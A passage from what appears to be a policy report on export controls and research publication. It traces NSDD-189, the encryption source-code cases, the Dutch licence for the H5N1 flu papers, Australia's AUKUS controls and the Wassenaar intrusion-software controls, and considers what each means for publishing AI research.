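President Reagan's answer was National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued on 21 September 1985. Its text, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research, both basic and applied, much as American export regulations do today. The products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the government was to classify the work. Agencies had to consider classification before awarding a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards.

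This rule was simpler than the panel's and had no grey area. Taken literally, it ruled out even the 60-day review unless a statute allowed one. A researcher could find out before starting whether the work was secret, and an official who wanted to control it had to use the formal classification system. *Physics Today*, the magazine of American physicists, welcomed the directive as a milestone in its editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*.

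The directive forbade restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this phrase a loophole. The memorandum that accompanied the directive to Cabinet members stressed agencies' power to control unclassified information under existing laws and did not mention a need for openness. The directive also applies only to federally funded research, so it has never protected or restricted the work that AI companies pay for themselves.

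### Encryption exports and source code as speech

The government relied on export law to control encryption into the 1990s. According to the National Research Council, most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the Munitions List in 1996, alongside weapons. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker with good computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let law enforcement recover the key. Almost every written comment opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard.

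The same rules covered source code, the text that programmers write. The State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. A federal judge in Washington upheld the decision in 1996.

Other courts disagreed. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley and sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not get a prompt review by a judge. The court later withdrew this opinion to rehear the case,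 but the rehearing never took place.

The ruling that stands is *Junger v. Daley*, from 2000. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that national security can sometimes outweigh this protection, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

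By then the government had relaxed the rules. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they notified the authorities. Landau (2014), in *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*, notes that businesses that needed secure computer networks had pressed for the change, and that even the NSA had come to support looser export rules by the late 1990s. The courts therefore helped to end the controls, but they were not the only cause.

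An AI researcher who publishes code could cite these rulings against a licensing requirement. The rulings offer weaker support for publishing model weights, because people don't read those numbers to learn a programmer's ideas. They also do little to protect people who have agreed to restrictions. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former Central Intelligence Agency officer to submit his writing for review, even though his book contained no classified information.

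### The argument over revising the doctrine

Critics of the 1985 policy say it assumes a long gap between discovery and use. The directive also covers applied research, but the Corson panel did defend openness partly by arguing that basic research might take 10 to 20 years to find an application. In AI the gap can be a few weeks, and with *s1* there was none. A shorter gap weakens the claim that an adversary gains little from reading a paper, but it also lets American companies use the research sooner, which is the advantage the panel was counting on.

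Donovan (2026), a former White House official for research security, makes a more basic objection in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, calling it incoherent to want information to be both open and out of the Chinese government's reach. Donovan also argues that the government has failed to carry out the directive's classification half. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health have no officials with the authority to classify new information as secret. They have to refer doubtful cases to other agencies, and Donovan has heard that such reviews almost never happen. Research funded by these agencies therefore usually stays open without anyone having decided whether to classify it.

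Donovan proposes giving the heads of these agencies the power to classify, and applying the official definitions of basic and fundamental research more strictly. Donovan thinks most applied research would suffer in a closed system, and prefers governing particular uses of AI to changing how all research is shared. Donovan also cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that access controls could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme that already costs about that much.

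Others are concerned about controlled unclassified information, a category that has emerged between open and secret. The National Academies warned in 2022 that it had blurred the line around fundamental research. Officials can restrict such information without classifying it, which the directive was meant to prevent.

Some members of Congress want tighter controls on collaboration. A House committee reported in September 2025 that about 1,400 publications funded by the Defense Department over two years acknowledged work with Chinese organisations, and that more than 700 of them involved bodies linked to China's defence industry. COGR, an association of research universities, notes that others have questioned the accuracy of the data. Even if the count is right, it doesn't measure harm. Anyone can read a published paper, so the extra risk from collaboration comes from what the Chinese partners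 learned while working on it.

Defenders of the directive reply that its wording needs no change. Colglazier, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, fears that a general system of risk assessment would make agencies too cautious and create many more categories of controlled but unclassified research. He wants leading researchers and security officials to jointly assess each field. The National Academies held a meeting in January 2023 to discuss modifying the directive, but the meeting produced no recommendations. Two years later, according to COGR, the Defense Department issued guidance reaffirming the directive. Its officials are to presume that basic research and applied research done on university campuses are fundamental unless specific controls are required.

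American policy has since moved towards checking people and funding while leaving papers open. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* contrasts this approach with classification and export control, which restrict information. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, barred companies on its list of Chinese military companies from receiving grants for fundamental research. The White House strategy of August 2026 adds automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects, but also directs agencies to reduce over-classification.

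This approach avoids the loss of access that hurt scientists after 1914, but it may drive away foreign students and researchers, as seems to have happened after 2016. Donovan adds that it protects the government's money but not the ideas, because an applicant who is refused a grant can take the same idea to another country. Donovan gives the example of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies. He then built China's ballistic missile programme.

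## Export licences for research in the Netherlands and Australia

Under the American directive of 1985, officials could in principle either classify a university paper or leave it alone. In 2012 the Dutch government instead required a virologist to get an export licence before sending a paper to an American journal. It acted on its own, since no government in Europe had ever demanded a licence for a scientific paper. In 2024 Australia passed a law against sharing some controlled knowledge with foreigners inside the country, including in university laboratories. It was following an ally, and made the change in return for freer trade in military technology with the United States and Britain.

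### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The natural virus seldom spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led a similar project in Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted one to *Nature*.

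The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, whether the journals should publish the results. The board had cleared two papers on the 1918 pandemic virus in 2005, as Enemark (2017) recounts in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*. But in December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it voted unanimously that the new papers should appear only without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

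The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, with Fouchier and Kawaoka among those attending. The participants accepted that someone could misuse the results, but favoured publishing them in full because they could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), the record of a committee debate in the Dutch lower house, one MP objected that the WHO panel was full of virologists, including the Rotterdam researchers, and had hardly any security experts.

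On 29 and 30 March the American board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its position. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority cited new evidence that the findings could improve disease surveillance. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would still allow misuse in the near term. In the doctoral thesis *Interferences between non-proliferation and science*, Charatsis (2016) infers that the revisions changed little beyond some terminology and a fuller account of the benefits. The board was therefore judging much the same papers as in December, but showing the details only to some readers was no longer an option.

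### Why vetted access failed

The board first recommended publishing a redacted paper and giving the rest only to scientists and health officials with a genuine need. This depended on a secure system for sharing the material, which American officials said in December they would try to build. By late March they had given up, which left the board to choose between full publication and none. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, says in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials blamed "various legal and security impediments".

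Export laws are meant to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but they were one of the impediments to limited distribution, the main alternative to open publication. American controls exempt basic research only while researchers share it openly. When both teams reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, and their papers became subject to American and Dutch controls. The researchers could no longer freely discuss their work with colleagues abroad. For the board's March meeting, both governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts could read the new drafts, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies afterwards.

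The journals pressed for publication. Bruce Alberts, editor of *Science*, said its default was to publish in full unless there was a way to get the details to those who needed them. Enemark also describes a diplomatic difficulty. Under a 2011 international agreement, countries share flu virus samples and expect to benefit from the research. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, warned the board that withholding methods could endanger this agreement. Many H5N1 samples came from developing countries, which might stop sending them if rich countries kept the results to themselves.

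During the Second World War, American contractors could share secret inventions with reliable suppliers because one government vetted everybody involved. The flu researchers who needed the details worked in many countries, and no single authority could vet them all. The WHO meeting concluded that setting up selective access would take time and wide consultation, and nobody had begun that work before the papers existed.

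Enemark proposes a permit for targeted export, which would let a government approve a list of named recipients. The permit would have given the Dutch government a third option besides censorship and full publication. A government using the permit would also send the findings to diplomats from every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion that it was hiding a weapons programme. Those member states include Russia, China and Iran. The permit might keep a method from amateurs and small groups, but any member state that was secretly building a weapon would receive the method.

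### The Dutch demand for a licence

The American debate surprised the Dutch government, which had no advisory board of its own and no law on publishing dangerous research. Van der Bruggen (2015), a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, says in the slides for a talk called *Gain-of-Function Debate* that officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available. European Union (EU) Regulation 428/2009 listed highly pathogenic H5 viruses as dual-use items, along with the knowledge needed to develop or produce them.

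On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending the detailed findings outside the EU required a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier at first refused to ask for one. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He also told NPR, in a report carried by GBH, that the First Amendment would protect *Science*'s right to publish once the journal formally had the revised paper, so the Dutch government had to stop him from submitting it.

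Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for trade, denied that this was a ban. He told the Tweede Kamer on 19 April 2012 that the manuscript needed a licence like any other dual-use export, and that he would weigh health, security and scientific freedom once an application arrived (*VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC*, 2012). An MP from the Socialist Party called it scientific censorship and asked why officials had not finished their assessment months earlier. The maximum penalty for exporting without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

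The government held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague on 23 April. Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and received an unconditional one on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's seven weeks later, on 22 June. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the gap to the licence, though ordinary editing may account for some of it.

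The licence led to no cuts in the paper, but it gave officials time to consult and made Dutch scientists aware that their publications could fall under export law. Fouchier had sent the original manuscript to *Science* in 2011, months before the Dutch government asked for a licence, and American officials and advisers had been reading it since then. The manuscript was therefore already outside Europe, where a foreign intelligence service could have sought it. The licence requirement could still have kept the findings from the general public.

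Enemark finds it unclear how the government reached its decision. The government had no reliable figures for the chance of a biological attack or an accident, and no common scale for comparing those risks with the benefits to public health. Fouchier argued that anyone with bad intentions could already find the methods in print. Enemark replies that a paper also collects and explains scattered information, so a reader needs less time and skill. But Enemark also cites research showing that weapons programmes depend heavily on organisation and management, which a paper can't transfer.

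### The rulings of 2013 and 2015

The Erasmus Medical Centre objected to the licence requirement even though Fouchier had his licence. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the District Court of Noord-Holland in Haarlem. Fouchier relied on the regulation's two exemptions, for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". He argued that other scientists had already published all his methods and that he only wanted to understand how the virus could become transmissible.

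The court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. It held that the regulation existed mainly to prevent the spread of weapons, so judges should read its exemptions narrowly. It reasoned that even if the methods were old, the team had made choices that led to new results, as the interest from *Science* suggested. The court also held that making a virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal, so the work was not basic research, and that scientists could not decide for themselves what counted as basic. The judges accepted that licensing could delay science, but gave priority to preventing proliferation. They dismissed Fouchier's argument that no other EU country would have demanded a licence as hypothetical.

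The Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in 2015 without deciding any of these questions. It held that Fouchier had nothing to gain from the case, because he had received the licence he asked for. In its view, the government should not have considered the objection, and the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. Enemark dates the decision to 18 June and van der Bruggen to 22 June. Some accounts use 15 July, the day the court put it online.

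Schippers told parliament that October that the ruling left the licensing system in place. In her answers (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2015), she said that researchers must check before publication whether they need a licence. Van der Bruggen had complained in August that the legal basis was still unclear. As the minister implied, no court had struck down the requirement, but no judgment still in force supported it either. The appeal ruling also makes it hard to settle whether the requirement is lawful, because a researcher who is granted a licence has no case. Only someone who is refused one, or who goes to court before applying, could get a court to decide it.

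### Applying a law for shipments to a paper

An ordinary export has a sender, a recipient and a purpose. A paper goes from its authors to an editor, then to reviewers who may live in several countries, and finally to anyone who reads it. Charatsis points out that each of the early steps could be a separate export, and that the regulation leaves it unclear whether the author or the editor would be responsible. The Dutch government avoided this problem by treating the manuscript as a single shipment to an American journal, with publication as the declared purpose. It treated Fouchier as the exporter because an author can withdraw a paper until it is published.

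This approach would be hard to apply to every paper, since the virologists' society estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. It would be even harder to apply to conferences. In an interview for The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, van der Bruggen says that Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details in public, though he had already announced the first results in Malta. Van der Bruggen adds that neither court said whether a researcher would need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, which readers abroad might open within minutes. Under the European Commission's later guidance, such access would count as an export.

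The Dutch academy had recommended a small permanent advisory board that scientists could consult about security while their research was still under way. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen says the academy regretted the decision, and points out that both offices belong to the government and that export control is only part of the problem. Such a board could have raised the security issue when Fouchier applied for funding, several years before he had anything to publish.

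The EU kept both exemptions when it replaced the 2009 regulation in 2021. The Haarlem ruling has no legal force, but its reasoning would make it difficult for AI researchers to argue that a paper containing listed technology was basic research. Most AI papers describe a way to make a system do something better, which is a practical goal by the court's standard. The researchers' best protection is that the control lists cover few general AI methods.

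### Australia's bargain with its allies

Australia changed its law because of AUKUS, the security partnership it announced with the United Kingdom and the United States in 2021. The partners wanted to exchange defence technology without a licence for each transfer. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that Australia needed export controls comparable to the American ones to do this. The *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* therefore created an exemption for the two allies and new offences for dealings with many other foreigners.

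The offences concern technology on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which has one part for munitions and another for dual-use items. Australia already controlled sending listed technology abroad. The Australian Department of Defence summarises the additions:

- Section 10A covers giving listed technology to a "non-exempt" foreign person inside Australia. This is close to the American deemed export rule.
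- Section 10B covers passing on goods or technology that had earlier left Australia, if they are munitions or among the more sensitive dual-use items. A company in a third country could therefore need an Australian permit to resell something it bought from an Australian supplier.
- Section 10C covers services connected with munitions, such as helping foreigners abroad to maintain, modify or operate them.

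Under section 10A, the need for a permit depends mainly on nationality. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) exempts people from countries on an official Foreign Country List and anyone with a recognised security clearance from Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada or New Zealand. Everyone else needs a permit unless another exception applies.

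Universities objected strongly to the proposal. Science|Business' *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration* reports fears that the proposal would prevent free discussion at international conferences and force researchers from outside the AUKUS countries to seek permits to work in Australian laboratories. After months of lobbying, Parliament passed a revised law on 27 March 2024. The main gain for universities was a broader exemption for fundamental research, as the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth describes it in *Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act*.

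The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2024* defines fundamental research as basic or applied research whose results the researchers intend to publish or would ordinarily be shared broadly. The results must also be free of any restriction on disclosure, "however imposed", for the security or defence of Australia or any foreign country. An Australian team would therefore lose its exemption if an American sponsor restricted disclosure for security reasons, but would not automatically lose it over a clause that only protected a company's patent.

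The Act's definition of controlled technology excludes technology that researchers produce during fundamental research. This is much stronger protection than the Dutch had, because it doesn't depend on proving that the work had no practical aim. But the exception covers only "technology", and the Act lists software separately, so a team that publishes controlled source code with its paper may still need a permit.

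The offences took effect on 1 March 2025, according to the employers' association Ai Group. There is still little published evidence of their effect on research. The University of Newcastle's *Legislative background* tells staff that the partners have waived permits for most military and dual-use items under the licence-free arrangement, but that anyone using the arrangement must still notify the authorities first. Permit counts would also miss any foreign students who stay away because the rule treats laboratory members differently by nationality.

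### One AI paper under both systems

Suppose a university team trains an AI model to pick out the sound of a submarine in signals from underwater microphones towed behind a ship. One author is a doctoral student from China, which is not on Australia's Foreign Country List. The team plans to publish the paper and its code, and no sponsor has imposed restrictions. Suppose also that the work falls under the control-list entry for software that processes such signals. The Dutch and Australian lists are similar here because both draw on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that both countries belong to.

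| Step | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The student works on the method in the university | No export licence, because nothing leaves the EU | No permit, because it is fundamental research |
| A supervisor emails the draft to a co-author in the United States | Licence needed, though a general licence may already cover it | No permit |
| The student opens the draft on a visit to China | Probably a licence, though the rules are unclear for someone who carries their own copy | No permit |
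| The team sends the paper to an American journal that anyone can read | Individual licence needed | No permit |
| The team posts the source code | Licence needed | Possibly a permit, because the exception does not mention software |

The Dutch column is based on the assumption that officials would follow the Haarlem court and treat submarine detection as a practical aim. If they instead accepted the work as basic research, the paper would need no licence.

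The results change if a defence agency funds the project and reserves the right to block publication for security reasons. In Australia the team loses the exemption, and the supervisor needs a permit before explaining the method to the student in person. The Dutch supervisor still needs no export licence for that conversation. Australian law can therefore be stricter than Dutch law about whom a supervisor may teach, although Dutch law is stricter about publishing the paper.

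Both systems would normally apply to an AI paper only if its technology matched an entry on the list, not just because an army could use it. A general recipe for training language models, like the one in the *s1* paper, has no obvious entry. EU governments can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they warn the exporter that it may contribute to a weapons programme, but they would have to know about the paper before it was published.

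Vetted access could cause the same trouble for this team as it did for the flu researchers. Suppose the Australian authors planned to publish openly, but then agreed to a security agency's request to show the paper only to approved readers. That agreement looks like a restriction on disclosure, "however imposed", so the method could become controlled technology. The supervisor might then need a permit to keep working with a student who helped to invent it. The authors could reply that the Act's test is how they conducted the research, and that they conducted it intending to publish. They could avoid the question by posting the paper at once, which gives even cautious researchers a reason not to restrict access.

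### Acting alone and acting with allies

The Dutch government acted alone and could make its own decision, but it largely followed the American one. When Bleker announced the licence, his ministry cited the advice the American board had given four weeks earlier and the US government's decision to accept it. Refusing the licence would have had some effect, since Fouchier's paper was the one that worried a third of the board. But it would not have stopped Kawaoka's paper, which reached similar findings by a different method and was outside Dutch control.

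American funding also influenced later Dutch research more than Dutch licences did. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. By September 2015 a Dutch broadcaster was reporting that the country's flu research had stopped because of American policy. Schippers replied that Dutch-funded work was continuing, and that projects funded largely by the United States could continue if they met the new American conditions.

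Australia adopted export offences modelled on American rules, and in return its companies and laboratories can exchange most controlled technology with the United States and the United Kingdom without permits. Some researchers must now check a colleague's nationality before sharing their work, although universities kept a broad exemption for work they intend to publish. Defence companies and laboratories receive most of the benefit, while much of the burden falls on universities with many students from countries not on Australia's exemption list.

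The arrangement covers listed defence and dual-use technology and does not guarantee Australia access to American AI. Australian users were among those who lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

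## The multilateral control on hacking software and its effect on research

The Wassenaar Arrangement, on which the Dutch and Australian control lists draw, is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. In 2013 the group added tools for breaking into computers. Supporters wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered much of what security researchers send each other when they repair flaws. The members took four years to correct the wording. By the 2020s Russia was blocking new controls, so like-minded states began to adopt matching controls without Russia.

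### How the Wassenaar Arrangement decides

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the Western allies' export control committee during the Cold War. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a short history by an American nonproliferation organisation, says that COCOM's 17 members began negotiating the new body in November 1993 and also wanted to give Russia better access to the world high-technology market. Russia became a founding member.

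The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the current members, which include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and every EU state except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members. Middle powers hold several of the offices in 2026. South Korea chairs the plenary, the Netherlands chairs the Experts Group, and Canada chairs the meeting of licensing and enforcement officers.

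Members propose changes to the control lists, experts negotiate them during the year, and in December the plenary adopts only those that every member accepts. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides its own licences, so the same text can become a stricter rule in one country than in another. Unlike COCOM's members, members cannot veto each other's exports.

General notes to the lists exempt both technology or software "in the public domain" and basic scientific research. The EU exemptions that Fouchier relied on in the bird flu case follow these notes. Neither exemption clearly protects a researcher who sends a practical finding to only one foreign colleague.

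### What the members agreed in 2013

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists reported that European companies had sold surveillance systems to governments that used them against dissidents. One product was FinFisher, which lets its operator copy files from a target's computer and switch on the microphone. In 2012 researchers found it in emails sent to Bahraini activists. Britain proposed a control on tools like FinFisher, and France proposed another on systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network.

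The British proposal depended on a definition of "intrusion software". To qualify, software has to meet two conditions:

- Its makers designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures.
- It either extracts or changes data on the device, or changes the normal path of a program so that the device runs instructions from outside.

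The members listed the systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the control console a police force would buy. They did not list intrusion software itself, but they did list the technology required to develop it, and that entry caused most of the trouble for researchers.

Security researchers often prove that a flaw is serious by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a device run someone else's instructions. Exploits fit the second condition almost exactly. A working exploit also usually has to defeat at least one of the countermeasures named in the definition, because those are standard on modern phones and computers. A researcher who explains an exploit to a foreign manufacturer could therefore be exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

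According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that the wording also covered defensive programs that "hook" into other software and modify its code. An article in Just Security expressed doubt that governments could write rules that covered the spyware FinFisher but not automatic updaters or information about vulnerabilities.

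The public-domain exemption made the problem worse for careful researchers, who usually report a flaw privately and wait for a repair before publishing. Under the 2013 text, a researcher could post the full method online without a licence, where criminals could read it, but might need a licence to send it only to the company that could fix the flaw. The bird flu researchers had faced the same difficulty when they agreed to limit who could read their papers.

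### The American draft and its critics

EU states and several others put the control into their own law within about a year. The United States moved more slowly and published a draft for comment on 20 May 2015. That draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), proposed a licence requirement for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from exports for the US government. Controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Applicants would have to hand over source code on request.

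Officials would by default refuse a licence for any item that had or supported "zero-day" exploit capabilities, meaning it could use flaws the manufacturer did not yet know about. Those are the flaws a manufacturer most needs to hear about. The draft promised favourable treatment for some business partners in friendly countries and for the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but companies would still have to apply for a licence.

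The Bureau admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have. It asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, and how many licences they would need for foreign employees in the United States under the deemed export rule. A security company with an international staff might have needed several licences just to discuss a new flaw internally.

EFF (2015), an American digital rights group, argued that Wassenaar did not require a rule as broad as the American draft. Britain's version was not meant to control exploits themselves and did not affect vulnerability reporting or "fuzzing", in which a tester feeds a program random input to make it fail. EFF thought the American draft could cover all of these and that it disregarded the protections in Wassenaar's general notes.

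The control's best-known practical effect was in Japan, where it was already law. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the Wassenaar export rules were difficult to comply with. Contestants won prizes for finding new flaws, which the company reported to the manufacturers. Most of the other harms were predicted effects of an American rule that never took effect, and nobody has measured how much research the control prevented elsewhere.

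### The case for the control

Supporters thought many of the critics had misread the text. Privacy International, a British campaign group, pointed out in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the control did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. In June 2015 the Bureau published a clarification of the draft's scope to calm the critics' fears. The supporters were right that exploits were not on the list, but its entry on technology could still cover a private explanation of how to build one.

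Their stronger argument was that a licence requirement lets a government examine the buyer and refuse the sale. Before the control, a company could often sell spyware to a foreign secret police force without anyone's permission. Under the American draft, officials were to consider human rights when reviewing licence applications. A licence requirement also lets prosecutors charge people who export without one. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling surveillance software to Turkey without an export licence.

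However, a government can still approve exports that require a licence. Israel controls spyware exports under its own law, and its defence ministry approved sales of the Pegasus program to governments that used it against journalists. The FinFisher case shows that the control could help punish a seller, but there is little evidence that it reduced the total supply of spyware.

### The 2017 exemptions

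The Commerce Department withdrew its draft after what Lawfare calls a deluge of comments. Changing the American rule alone would have left the same wording in other countries' laws, so the US government asked the other members to reopen the text. BSA (2017), a trade association of software companies, welcomed the government's decision to bring the matter back to that year's negotiations. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to internet defences.

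In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the entries on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also narrowed the entry on software, which had covered tools that "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software. It now covers tools that command and control such software, and excludes authorised software updates.

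Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the result. Its author had worried less about the effect on security products than about vulnerability disclosure and researchers sharing the control tools of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But the new exemptions apply to technical information, so a researcher who sends a colleague a working control tool still has to check the entry on software.

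Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made in Germany and works out how to exploit it. For this case, the table compares the 2013 text, as the American draft would have applied it, with the revised text.

| What the researcher does | 2015 US draft | Wassenaar text since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the full method on a public website | No licence | No licence |
| Sends the method privately to the German manufacturer so that it can repair the router | Licence needed | Exempt as vulnerability disclosure |
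| Sends a Japanese response team details of an attack that is using the flaw | Licence needed if the details show how to build the attack | Exempt as cyber incident response |
| Teaches the method in a private course for paying students abroad | Licence needed | Still controlled |
| Sells the method to a foreign company that wants to break into routers | Licence needed | Still controlled |
| Sells a foreign police force a system for installing and running spyware | Licence needed | Still controlled |

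The revised text therefore protects the researcher who helps repair the router but gives teaching no special protection. A university course that publishes its materials could rely on the public-domain exemption, but a closed training course could not.

The United States did not bring its version into force until March 2022. It waives the licence requirement for many transfers that remain controlled, with tighter limits on foreign government customers and on buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The rule was still complicated enough that the Bureau of Industry and Security published *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), which address questions such as whether research changes its legal classification when someone sends it abroad to report a flaw.

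### Why like-minded states stopped waiting

The members could correct the 2013 text because none of them objected. Such agreement became harder to count on after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, identified three weaknesses in the arrangement: it needs unanimity, holds only one plenary a year and has no workable way to expel Russia, which would not vote for its own removal. Russia could also veto proposals that might harm its economic or security interests.

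Russia was blocking additions to the list, which mattered most for fast-moving technology such as quantum computers and the equipment for making advanced chips. Several governments that wanted to control these turned to plurilateral controls, meaning matching national controls that like-minded states adopt without the consent of the full forum. Between May 2023 and July 2024, Spain, France, Britain and Canada each introduced national controls on quantum computers. All four used the same technical thresholds, starting at 34 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) combined with a limit on the error rate. The governments had evidently agreed on the text before adopting it separately.

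The European Union's common list was supposed to follow decisions of the multilateral groups, which created a legal problem when Russia blocked new controls. In May 2024, EU ministers committed to finding a way to adopt the blocked controls that the other Wassenaar members supported, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's trade commissioner, wanted the Union to move closer to a single set of controls.

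### The American licence exception

The United States joined these states on 6 September 2024 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), which added 18 entries to the American list. The entries cover quantum computers and the cooling systems and chips that work with them, technology for a new type of transistor, and machines that print metal parts. The law firm Covington's summary, *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), describes the rule as a framework for controls that the United States and its allies adopt outside a multilateral regime.

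Each of these items needs a licence for every destination. Officials presume approval for most Wassenaar members and refusal for countries such as China and Russia, and they judge the rest case by case. But a new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, removes the requirement for exports to states that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item, and for re-exports among them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists which countries qualify for the exception for each item, and from what date. For metal printing machines, Italy and the United Kingdom qualified on the first day, Finland on 17 September, Norway on 1 November and the Netherlands on 2 December. Until then, an American company needed a licence to sell such a machine to a Dutch factory. The Bureau also added Denmark and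 Japan for some items on 17 September.

A state's controls count as equivalent if their technical parameters substantially match the American ones, even if the state does not copy American rules about people. Britain qualified at once although it has no deemed export rule, whereas Australia had to adopt something close to one for its AUKUS exemption. Not having to copy those rules makes joining a plurilateral control less disruptive to a middle power's university laboratories. However, the Bureau alone decides who qualifies, so a participating state still depends on an American judgement.

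The Bureau also made an unusual concession to research in quantum information science. It issued a general licence, under which employers report each year on the foreign staff who have access, rather than requiring a licence for each researcher from a country such as China. It noted that more than half of American degrees in the field go to temporary residents and that progress depends on foreign employees, and it thought individual licences would be "devastating" to future work. It imposed the deemed export requirement on metal printing, for which it said it lacked comparable information.

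The controls may slow purchases of equipment more than the spread of knowledge. Chinese physicists have built quantum processors with more than 100 qubits and published the results. Published research also remains exempt from the controls, so a foreign laboratory can read how an American team designed a quantum chip even if it cannot buy the refrigerator needed to cool it.

### Two tracks in 2026

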